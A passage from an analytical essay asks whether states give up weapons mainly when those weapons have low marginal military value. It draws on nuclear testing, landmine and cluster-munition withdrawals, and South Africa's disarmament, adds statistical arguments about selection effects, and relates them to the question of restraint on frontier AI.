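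Inspection catches faults that nobody thought to simulate. Each year, workers at the Pantex plant in Texas take apart at least one weapon of every type, and engineers test the parts. The Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025) describes a machine that applies acceleration, spin, vibration and shock at the same time, because parts react differently when these stresses combine.

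The laboratories have also replaced some tests of weapon effects. Warheads must keep working near another nuclear explosion. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that the agency tests their electronics at the National Ignition Facility and is building more equipment at Sandia. But laboratory experiments don't send the same signal as a nuclear explosion, which seismographs around the world can detect.

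Replacing nuclear tests has been expensive. Miller puts the 1985 testing budget at about $1.65 billion in today's money. For 2026, NNSA asked for $4.2 billion for stockpile research, technology and engineering, which covers much more than replacing tests. Heavy spending on the alternative is one reason the United States loses little by not testing.

### France and China

A country's stock of old test data affects how much it would gain from another explosion. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* credits the United States with 1,030 of the world's 2,056 nuclear tests. (The official American total of 1,054 also includes 24 joint tests with Britain.)

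| Country | Test explosions | Last explosion | Simulation when testing ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1992 | Program not yet created |
| France | About 210 | January 1996 | Final tests gathered data for it |
| China | About 45 | July 1996 | Limited, with few past tests to check it against |

France prepared to replace nuclear tests with simulation before giving them up for good, a sequence that people often attribute to the United States. President François Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, before France had a working substitute. His successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed them in 1995 despite protests around the world. France exploded six devices in the Pacific, partly to check a new submarine warhead and partly to collect data for simulation. It then closed the test site and built a large laser of its own near Bordeaux.

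France and the United States both stopped testing in 1992 without a finished substitute, but only the American halt lasted. The United States had about five times as many past tests to draw on, so it could more easily wait. Chirac also disagreed with Mitterrand about testing, as Bush had with Congress. Still, Chirac accepted a lot of political damage for six explosions, which suggests that the French government valued the data highly.

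China did not join the testing halt of the early 1990s. It tested in October 1993 although more than 20 countries had urged it not to, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). It continued testing until 1996. Outside analysts generally think it was developing smaller warheads for new missiles. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that China and France insisted during the treaty negotiations that they needed final tests.

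China would probably still gain more from testing than the United States would. It now has fast computers and large lasers, but it has conducted fewer than one test explosion for every 20 American ones, and a better computer cannot supply the measurements that more tests would have provided. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2026), Russia and China both have "far more to gain" from renewed testing. The experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) also expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

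If an American test led other nuclear states to test, rivals would therefore learn more than the United States would, and the marginal value of testing to the United States could be negative. Outsiders know little about how good Chinese simulations are, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Tests are even more valuable to a country that has never built a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* argues that such a country could have very little confidence in an untested two-stage weapon. The most experienced states therefore lose the least from a general ban, which also protects their lead. This gives the United States a military reason to want one.

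### President Trump's instruction

In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The administration alleges that Russia and China secretly carried out small nuclear tests in 2019 and 2020. Both countries deny it, and some experts doubt the evidence. Three days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned tests as "noncritical explosions" (Madhani, 2025, *Trump’s nuclear weapons tests will involve ‘noncritical explosions,’ not atomic blasts*).

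In March 2026, officials were still working out how to carry out the order, and the State Department's senior arms control official did not rule out full underground explosions (Navy Times 2026). On 30 September, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada (NNSA 2026) to imitate a nuclear test of the kind China is alleged to conduct (Trevithick 2026). Such a test takes place in a large cavity that muffles the shock, so the experiment should help the United States detect cheating, but it does not improve American warheads. By early December 2026, the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion.

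Officials responsible for American nuclear weapons say they don't need explosive tests. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the country's nuclear forces, endorsed the latest annual finding that the arsenal is safe and reliable without them. Energy Secretary Wright told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that reliability did not require explosive tests, according to the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026). He added that the president might have "other reasons" to test. He did not name any, but a political signal is the most obvious candidate.

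Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, distrusts the annual assessments. He argues in a September 2025 paper, which Miller set out to rebut, that the process has become partly political and that the laboratories have a vested interest in simulation. He compares relying on it to putting a new aircraft into service without a test flight.

The laboratories benefit from the money, but they also had an interest in testing in 1992, when Miller opposed tighter limits, and he has since changed his mind. Wright and Correll had less reason to play down the value of testing, because they serve a president who had just called for it. Their statements are therefore stronger evidence than the laboratories' own, although both men depend on the laboratories for much of the technical detail.

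Miller admits that overconfidence is a serious risk for the laboratories. He does not think a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably succeed and make designers even more confident. A long series of difficult experiments, some of them failures, might make designers humbler, but he thinks it would cost too much. He recommends an outside review of all the classified evidence, which was last done in 1999.

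The case against testing would weaken if the United States moved far from designs it has already tested. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization, says NNSA is shifting from extending the life of old warheads to building new ones. Miller replies that the new designs differ from tested ones only in some details. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also judged in 2002 that engineers could use proven nuclear parts in new weapons without adding uncertainty if they left those parts largely unchanged. Neither argument covers a radically new design, and the JASON panel assumed there would be none.

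### Destructive tests against satellites

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from the earth's surface or the air to their target. The pledge did not depend on what any other country did. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter.

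The United States had already shown that it could destroy satellites. An American fighter jet hit one with a missile in 1985, and a Navy ship destroyed a failing spy satellite with a modified missile-defense interceptor in 2008. The Navy still has interceptors of that family, and testing them against missiles exercises many of the same skills. The pledge allows the United States to keep such weapons, use them in a war, and test them without hitting anything.

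Another destructive test would have taught the military little, and it would also have put more American satellites at risk than any other country's. Some debris from the 1985 test stayed in orbit for almost two decades. In 2022, American companies and agencies owned more than half of all working satellites, and the armed forces depended on them for communications, navigation and finding targets.

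The anti-satellite pledge fits the low-value thesis better than the nuclear halt does, because the United States had already proved that it could destroy a satellite, and had a substitute for testing, before it gave anything up. The pledge may have been a military disadvantage at greater heights, since neither American target was more than about 600 kilometers up and the United States has never proved that it can destroy a satellite in a much higher orbit. But debris from a test there would stay in space far longer, so it could also do more damage to American satellites.

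## Weapons kept, given up and taken back

The American decisions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests all ended in some kind of renunciation. If low military value explains these decisions, states should have kept the weapons they valued most and taken back those that became more useful. Checking this requires a wider range of cases, including some in which states gave up nothing.

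### Thirteen decisions

In the table, a weapon's value is rated high if the officials and commanders responsible for it thought nothing else could do its job. It is rated medium if they found the weapon useful but partly replaceable, and low if they saw little use for it or had a good substitute. The ratings are based on opinions held before each decision. They are rough, and a specialist could reasonably move several of them by one step.

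| Weapon | Value judged beforehand | Alone or by treaty? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1921–36 | High | Treaty proposals | Kept; limits on their use failed |
| Bombers, 1923–34 | High | Treaty proposals | Kept |
| American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, from 1972 | High | Treaties | Kept, in limited numbers |
| Guns in Japan, from 1607 | High in battle, low against foreign enemies | Alone | Restricted for about 250 years, then taken back |
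| Environmental warfare, United States, 1972 | Low | Alone, then by treaty | Given up |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons, 1990–91 | High until 1988, then disputed | Alone | Given up |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, United States, 1991 | Low on land, medium at sea | Alone, with an appeal to Moscow to follow | Given up on land; partly returning at sea |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Treaty | Given up |
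| Neutron bomb, United States, 1978 | Medium | Alone, but open to review | Taken back in 1981 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Medium | Treaty | Given up until the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| Landmines, United States, 2014 | Medium | Alone | Taken back in 2020 and again in 2025 |
| Landmines, Baltic states, Finland and Poland | Medium on joining, higher by 2025 | Treaty | Taken back in 2025–26 |
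| Cluster munitions, Lithuania | Low on joining, higher by 2024 | Treaty | Taken back in 2025 |

No state in the table, except possibly South Africa, unilaterally gave up a weapon that it valued highly against the enemies it expected to face. Presidents Carter and Obama acted unilaterally on the neutron bomb and the landmine, which many American officers wanted, but later presidents reversed both decisions within six years.

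Japan fits this pattern even though guns had helped decide its civil wars. Scharre and Lamberth list an order by the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, as effectively prohibiting gun production, and they give political control as the motive. Historians dispute how complete the restriction was, and regional lords kept many old guns. The shoguns' likeliest enemies were other Japanese lords, so guns endangered the shoguns more than they helped them. No foreign army threatened Japan for most of the shoguns' rule. After American warships arrived in 1853, both the shogun and the lords bought modern rifles.

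### Submarines and bombers

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Many delegates expected submarines to be useful only for coastal defense because of their short range, but the conference rejected the ban. By 1918, German submarines had sunk thousands of merchant ships, which made their military value clear.

Britain proposed a ban on submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and others refused. Britain had the most to gain from a ban because it relied on imported food and had a huge surface fleet. Submarines therefore helped its rivals more than they helped Britain, which is one way a weapon can have low marginal value. Yet Britain kept its own submarines, since scrapping them would have given up some military value and left the French and Japanese boats in service. This case suggests that a weapon's usefulness to rivals is a reason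 to seek a treaty, but is seldom enough to make a state give the weapon up alone.

Public hostility to submarines did not change the outcome either. The American delegation in Washington received about 400,000 letters and telegrams in favor of limiting them and about 4,000 against.

Governments then tried to limit how navies used submarines. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and get its crew to safety before sinking it. But a submarine depends on hiding, is easy to ram or shoot when it surfaces, and has no room for another ship's crew. Obeying the rules meant giving up most of what made the weapon useful. Germany dropped the rules within weeks of the start of war in 1939, and the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

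Bombers were thought to be much more valuable than they were, at least against civilian morale. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. Officers who believed this were unlikely to give up bombers, whatever later wars might show.

Negotiators also could not agree on what to limit. In League of Nations talks in 1926–27, they argued over whether to measure air power by engine horsepower, carrying capacity or personnel numbers (Ford 2021, *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*). Each government tended to favor the measure that suited its own air force. Civilian aircraft were another problem, because a country with many airliners could convert them for war.

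Scharre and Lamberth offer a different explanation for the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They point out that neither Britain nor Germany expected bombing to bring a quick victory, and they think limits failed mainly because the rules were complicated and easy to break by accident. That may explain why restraint in using bombers broke down, but not why every major power built them.

### Carter's neutron bomb and Bush's short-range weapons

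A neutron bomb is a small nuclear weapon that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it because the radiation could kill Soviet tank crews through their armor while doing less damage to nearby German towns. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe that could destroy the same tanks, so the new weapon was partly redundant. Its advantage was that NATO might be more willing to use it. That would make the threat more believable, but it was also why critics opposed the weapon.

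In April 1978, after months of protest in Europe, President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb against the advice of his senior advisers. He said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint, so he had not fully renounced the weapon. Within months he approved production of some parts. In August 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Reagan ordered production of complete weapons, and the United States built several hundred. It stored them at home and never deployed them in Europe.

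Scharre and Lamberth count the neutron bomb as a success for tacit restraint between the superpowers, which is fair if success means keeping the weapon out of Europe. But the case is weak evidence that a state will forgo a weapon its military wants, because it was closer to a three-year delay than a renunciation.

President George H. W. Bush gave up much more in September 1991. He ordered the destruction of all American nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 in total, and removed tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

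The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July. Most of the ground weapons in Europe could now reach only Germany and the new democracies to its east, and Bush said that a surprise Soviet invasion was no longer realistic. The United States also kept several hundred nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe, which could serve many of the same purposes. Acting also had unusually large benefits, because Soviet hard-liners had attempted a coup in August and Washington wanted Moscow to collect its scattered short-range weapons before it lost control of them.

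Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days. Ford, who was the senior American official for arms control until shortly before his 2021 speech, says that the United States carried out its promises while Russia refused to dismantle its weapons as it had pledged. Russia's failure would have been a good excuse to rebuild the artillery shells if American commanders had badly missed them, but no administration has rebuilt them. In 2023, however, Congress required the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, because many members thought that Russia and China had made such a weapon useful again.

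### South Africa

South Africa is the hardest case for the low-value thesis. Each of its six bombs could have destroyed the center of a city, and the country had no other nuclear weapons to make them redundant. No ally promised to protect it. In February 1990, five months after becoming president, F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled without asking any rival to disarm in return. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991.

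The bombs' marginal value depended on how South Africa meant to use them. The government had adopted a three-stage strategy. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny having the bomb. If a Soviet-backed force seriously threatened the country, it would secretly tell the United States and other Western governments, hoping to frighten them into helping. If that failed, it would announce the bomb or test one. The strategy included no plans for battlefield use, and the bombs were no help against unrest at home.

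The threat this strategy was meant to counter had largely gone by the time de Klerk gave his order. In December 1988, Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, where about 50,000 were stationed and had fought South African forces, and South Africa agreed to let neighboring Namibia become independent. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. With the Soviet Union retreating, a secret warning from Pretoria would also have been less likely to alarm Washington.

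These events partly answer the charge of circularity. The evidence that the threat had fallen comes from the public agreement on Angola, signed 14 months before the order, rather than from de Klerk's later explanation of his decision.

There is also evidence that the government still valued the program. In the late 1980s the state arms company was finishing a new plant for more advanced warheads, which a government would be unlikely to build for a weapon it thought useless. But much of that spending came from plans made before the settlement, and organizations often keep building after the reason is gone. A more serious objection is that the threat might have returned. Six finished bombs cost little to store, and a cautious government could have kept them as insurance.

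De Klerk's government had strong reasons to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons. Keeping them would have prolonged the country's isolation just as the government was trying to end sanctions. The government also expected to lose power to the African National Congress, and Poor Toulabi connects this expectation with the disarmament. If this was the main motive, the word "state" in the thesis is a problem, because a weapon can be valuable to a country but a liability to a government that fears whoever will inherit it. The Tokugawa shoguns were in a similar position when they kept guns from other lords.

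Events after 1994 suggest that the bombs were worth little to the country as well. South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, under international inspection, so the new government had the material to start again if it had wanted to leave the treaty, but it never tried. This is imperfect evidence of low military value, because the new government also had a better reputation to lose than its predecessor.

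The marginal value of the bombs to South Africa had probably fallen a long way by 1990, so the case fits the thesis. They lost value because the danger they were meant for went away. The weapons were neither redundant nor unreliable, and South Africa had no substitute for them. The disappearance of a danger also explains part of what Bush did in 1991. It is a less reassuring reason for low value than redundancy, because a danger can come back.

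Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and had a possible enemy next door. It gave them up by 1996, but only after negotiating for money, reactor fuel and promises to respect its borders. Ukraine did not fully control the warheads, so their value to it is uncertain. Still, it expected some danger and bargained, unlike a state that disarmed on its own after its danger had passed.

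### The return of landmines

A reversal is a better test than a renunciation because the country, the weapon and the treaty stay the same, so researchers can look at what changed. If low military value was sustaining the restraint, a rise in that value should end it.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or approaches them. Armies use them partly to protect anti-tank mines, which soldiers on foot could otherwise find and remove. The treaty still allows anti-tank mines, including those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with them, so its members kept a partial substitute for the banned mines.

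The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before the recent withdrawals, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia's neighbors were slow to join. Finland did so only in 2012, after a long debate about how else to defend its border with Russia, and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland ratified the treaty later in 2012.

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, and each notice started a six-month waiting period (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

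All five countries cited the increased military danger from Russia (Lehto, 2025, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that the decision was based on an assessment of the country's defense needs, and that the mines would supplement its other capabilities. Russian minefields had helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which gave planners a recent example of what mines could do along a long front.

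Three of these five governments are also preparing to buy or make the weapons, which suggests that they are not citing military need merely as an excuse, as governments sometimes do. By October 2026 Finland was moving to restart domestic production and planned to build a million mines, about as many as it had destroyed (Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Lithuania planned to produce mines with Finland, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* (2026) reports that Poland has consulted manufacturers about contracts for millions of mines and that a company in Bydgoszcz wants the work.

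Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022. They noted that Finland and Ukraine had suggested in 2014 that they might withdraw, and that after the Cold War many countries may have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using. They wrote this before the withdrawals, so they could not have fitted their explanation to the result.

The five countries' restraint had for years been unilateral with respect to Russia, the enemy they feared, because Russia had never accepted the ban. It was not unilateral in the usual sense, since the five were treaty members.

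Some details don't fit this explanation as well. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, yet no country left the treaty until 2025. When the ministers made their recommendation, Estonia's defense minister said that his country had no plans to make, store or use the mines, so Estonia seems to have left mainly out of solidarity and to keep its options open. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, has stayed in the treaty. Evidently, a government will break a promise only when a weapon's military value rises a lot or the rise coincides with something else.

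Leaving the treaty had also become politically easier. In November 2024, President Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which made it harder for Washington to object when allies wanted them. The five neighbors also left together, so they shared the criticism. The treaty's other members expressed regret, and some delegates denied that the mines had any military usefulness that could outweigh the harm to civilians. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

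Ukraine is a member, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country complete a withdrawal while it is at war. The other members rejected the move. The drafters wrote the withdrawal rule for wartime, when a country most wants the weapon, but it did not stop Ukraine from declaring a suspension.

American policy on landmines has been less stable than the treaty. In 2014 President Obama unilaterally limited their use to the Korean Peninsula, where the military said it still needed them. President Trump lifted the limits in 2020, Biden restored them in 2022, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy on 2 December 2025. Hegseth's memo lets commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves after a time. The value of mines to the United States cannot have changed that often. Presidents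 disagreed about a weapon of middling value, and nothing outside the executive branch bound them to their predecessors' choices.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The 2008 treaty banning these weapons shows how governments protect the versions they value. Scharre and Lamberth report that Australia made sure the definition excluded its artillery shells that release two anti-tank submunitions. The United States, Russia and China again stayed out of the treaty.

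Lithuania joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2011 and reported having no stocks, so it had almost nothing to give up at the time. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, when Ukraine had been firing American cluster shells for about a year. The government gave notice on 6 September, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw. It argued that the weapons were effective against large attacking forces, that Russia was using them in Ukraine, and that a country preparing to defend itself should not rule them out in advance.

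Lithuania has been free to buy cluster munitions since it left the treaty banning them. Its case is weaker evidence than Finland's plan for a million mines, because leaving a treaty is easy and a government can do it as a signal. But both withdrawals fit the low-value thesis. The collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles fits it too. Russia tested missiles that the treaty banned, China was free to build them because it had never joined, and the United States left in 2019.

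### How general studies treat military value

Several studies compare many weapons, which should make them less dependent on a few well-known cases. Their results mostly support the thesis, but none assesses a weapon's military value independently of whether states kept it or gave it up.

The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarize, identifies six properties that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds it causes, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. He judges effectiveness by whether a weapon can reach targets others cannot, or win a battle or war outright. These standards are sensible, but he applies them by reading each weapon's history and gives no scores.

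Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, identifies eight traits that successful bans tend to share, including that the weapon has little military usefulness and that other means can achieve the same end. She argues that most failed bans covered weapons that were both extremely effective and unique at the time. Her distinction between effective and uniquely effective weapons is close to the distinction between total and marginal value.

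Lasers that permanently blind soldiers are a good example of a weapon with low marginal military value, since armies could use dazzling lasers instead. The 1995 ban covered only weapons designed to blind. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) argues that the ban succeeded partly because armies could still use lasers for aiming and other purposes, even if these sometimes blinded people by accident.

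Crootof also named two possible exceptions. Chemical weapons had been useful in many situations, yet the ban on them was among the most effective. The United States had long argued that it needed banned landmines, but it had just committed to stop producing or acquiring them, a commitment that lasted less than six years.

Scharre and Lamberth's best evidence that military value usually outweighs a weapon's horror is that states have given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Their survey lists 44 attempts at control, from ancient rules on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. It records each attempt's date, legal status, type of limit, result and motive, but not the weapon's military value. Readers therefore cannot check how often valuable weapons escaped control, and must rely on their account of each case. Only three of the 44 involve no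 formal rule or agreement: sawback bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs.

Lamberth and Scharre's later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), again finds that arms control works mostly for less valuable weapons. It also cites the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that unilateral restraint was rare. He studied conduct during wars, when holding back alone is most dangerous, so his finding is weak evidence of how often states give up weapons in peacetime.

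The largest collection is the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analyzed 128 of its agreements from 1817 to 2021 for a research event in April 2026. They sorted the agreements by level of oversight, from independent inspection to none, and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The analysis reports no measure of military value, so it cannot show whether states accept weak oversight when a weapon matters little to them, as they might because a rival who cheats would gain little. It also covers only agreements, so it leaves out South Africa's decision to disarm alone and every weapon that states never agreed to limit.

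## What low-value cases can show about a high-value technology

Most of the weapons that states have given up alone had low marginal military value. A list of these renunciations cannot show whether value made any difference, and it contains very few valuable weapons. It therefore doesn't establish that no state would ever give up a valuable weapon or slow frontier AI first, as some people conclude, or that states could do so because they have acted alone before, as others reply.

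### The weapons that states kept

Suppose that states have 100 weapons, 80 of low value and 20 of high value, and that they renounce 10% of each kind. Value then has no effect on whether a weapon is renounced, but eight of the ten renounced weapons are of low value because 80% of all the weapons were. Someone who studied only those ten renunciations might wrongly infer that low value had caused them.

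The same ten renunciations could also come from a world in which value matters a great deal.

| | Value has no effect | Value has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value weapons | 80 | 40 |
| Low-value weapons given up | 8 (10%) | 8 (20%) |
| High-value weapons | 20 | 60 |
| High-value weapons given up | 2 (10%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Low-value share of renunciations | 80% | 80% |

In the right-hand column, states are six times as likely to give up a low-value weapon as a high-value one. A simple relation connects the numbers in each column:

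low-value renunciations ÷ high-value renunciations = (low-value weapons ÷ high-value weapons) × (renunciation rate for low-value weapons ÷ rate for high-value weapons)

The left-hand column gives 4 = 4 × 1, and the right-hand column gives 4 = ⅔ × 6. The ratio of the two rates measures the effect of military value, and calculating it requires knowing how many weapons of each kind states had, including those they kept.

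People want to know what leads states to renounce weapons, but they see only the weapons that states renounced. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the outcome people want to explain has determined which cases they see.

Nobody has counted the world's weapons by marginal value. A large army has hundreds of types of weapon, and most have some substitute, so low marginal value is probably common. If so, a list of mostly low-value renunciations is weak evidence for the low-value thesis. But armies also retire many old weapons without announcing it, and counting all of those would strengthen the thesis.

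A renunciation is more informative when it can be compared with a decision to keep a weapon. In 1969 Nixon's administration reviewed biological and chemical weapons together, gave up biological weapons, which its military leaders valued less, and kept chemical weapons. This is good evidence that military value mattered to that decision, but it covers only one pair of weapons.

### Beyond the range of the data

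Even a complete count of low-value weapons would provide little evidence about high-value ones. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. The data cover only part of the range of military value, so any conclusion about the rest is extrapolation.

Suppose we could score every weapon's marginal value from 0 to 100, and all the known cases scored between 0 and 20. Two invented curves give the percentage chance that a state renounces a weapon. The first is 30 minus half the value, with a minimum of zero. The second is 1,200 divided by the sum of the value and 40.

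| Value of the weapon | Chance on the straight line | Chance on the flattening curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 25% | 24% |
| 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 40 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 0% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 0% | 9% |

The straight line and the flattening curve are never much more than one percentage point apart at values between 0 and 20. Reliably telling a 25% rate from a 24% rate would take more than 10,000 independent cases, and there have been only a few dozen. Yet at a value of 80, the chance of renunciation is zero on the straight line and 10% on the flattening curve.

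How the chance of renunciation changes as weapons become more valuable depends on how the benefits of renouncing them change. If the benefits stay about the same, then above some value the loss always outweighs them, and the chance falls to zero. But the weapons most useful to their owners may also be the most dangerous to everyone. Giving them up could then bring much larger benefits, and the chance would fall more slowly.

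The American decision to renounce biological weapons cannot settle this, because both the loss and the benefits were small. People who want one country to slow frontier AI usually expect very large benefits from restraint, so their argument depends on something like the flattening curve, while their critics tend to assume the straight line.

### What failures to renounce can add

Data on valuable weapons must come largely from cases in which states refused to give them up. Suppose a researcher finds 12 independent high-value cases with no renunciations. If the true chance of renunciation is *p*, the probability of seeing none in 12 cases is (1 − *p*)¹². When *p* is 10%, as on the flattening curve at a value of 80, that probability is 28%, so 12 refusals in a row would be unsurprising. It drops to 5% when *p* is about 22%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound, and the researcher has good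 reason to reject any higher rate.

| Independent cases with no renunciation | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Only three weapons in the previous section's 13 decisions have a plain rating of high: submarines, bombers, and American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. States kept all three, so the estimated rate of renunciation for high-value weapons is zero, with an upper bound of 63%. The ratings of Japan's guns and South Africa's bombs are open to dispute. If a specialist rated both as high, the estimate would rise to two out of five, or 40%, with a 95% range from about 5% to 85%.

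The contrast with low-value weapons looks stronger. Three of the 13 entries are rated simply "low": environmental warfare, blinding lasers and Lithuania's cluster munitions. States gave up all three, although Lithuania later reversed its decision. If value had no effect and states gave up three of these six weapons, they would give up exactly the three low-value ones one time in 20.

The six cases are not the fair sample that calculation assumes. They include no low-value weapon that a state kept, although such weapons are easy to find. The United States, for example, kept its biological arsenal for years after it had thousands of nuclear warheads. The high-value cases are there because somebody proposed limits and historians wrote about the failure, so valuable weapons that nobody tried to ban, such as ordinary artillery, are missing. Adding the missing weapons would lower both the renunciation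 rate for low-value weapons and the upper bound on the rate for high-value ones, but nobody knows by how much.

The high-value cases also concern treaties. No major power seriously considered scrapping its submarines or bombers unilaterally. Still, a government that refuses to give up a weapon even when its rivals would give it up too is unlikely to do so with nothing in return, so these refusals have some bearing on unilateral decisions.

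The cases are also not independent. Many of the same governments discussed submarines and bombers in the same two decades, with the same fears about each other. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty together. Suppose the 12 imaginary cases fell into three groups of four, and decisions within a group had a correlation of 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (3 × 0.5), which leaves the equivalent of 4.8 independent cases. The upper bound then rises from 22% to about 46%.

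The United States has kept its nuclear weapons for 81 years, but these are far from 81 independent decisions, because a government that keeps its weapons one year mostly continues the same policy the next. Treating each year as a separate test would give a much lower upper bound on the chance of renunciation, below 4% a year. Even a rate of 3.6% a year would add up to a 67% chance over 30 years.

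### Treaties that ask for little

Political scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, had found that states generally comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They concluded that enforcement did not matter much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway.

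They compare this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at 15 concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are unnecessary. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To tell whether the cuts did harm, she also has to know how hard the pieces were.

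For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, deeper tariff cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits. The threat of a two-period trade war is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

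The arms control record partly fits this argument. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%, so it constrained neither superpower much. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and states often broke it. For example, one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%.

Some later treaties went deeper without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this about the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the START agreement, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. They doubt that these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. The doubt is reasonable, but it also exposes a weakness in their measure. Depth depends on what states would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe, and they admit that their estimates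 of it are crude.

The same reasoning applies to unilateral renunciation. The United States has kept its promise to give up biological weapons for more than 50 years. If that meant giving up very little military value, the record is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to give up a weapon of high value.

A later dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty shows how hard it is to correct for selection, even with good data. Under the article, countries promise not to restrict payments to foreigners for trade and similar transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had made this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not.

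Von Stein (2005) points out in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the promise may not have caused the whole difference. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the last few years before signing. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Any difference in their health afterward might come from the drug or from whatever led them to choose it.

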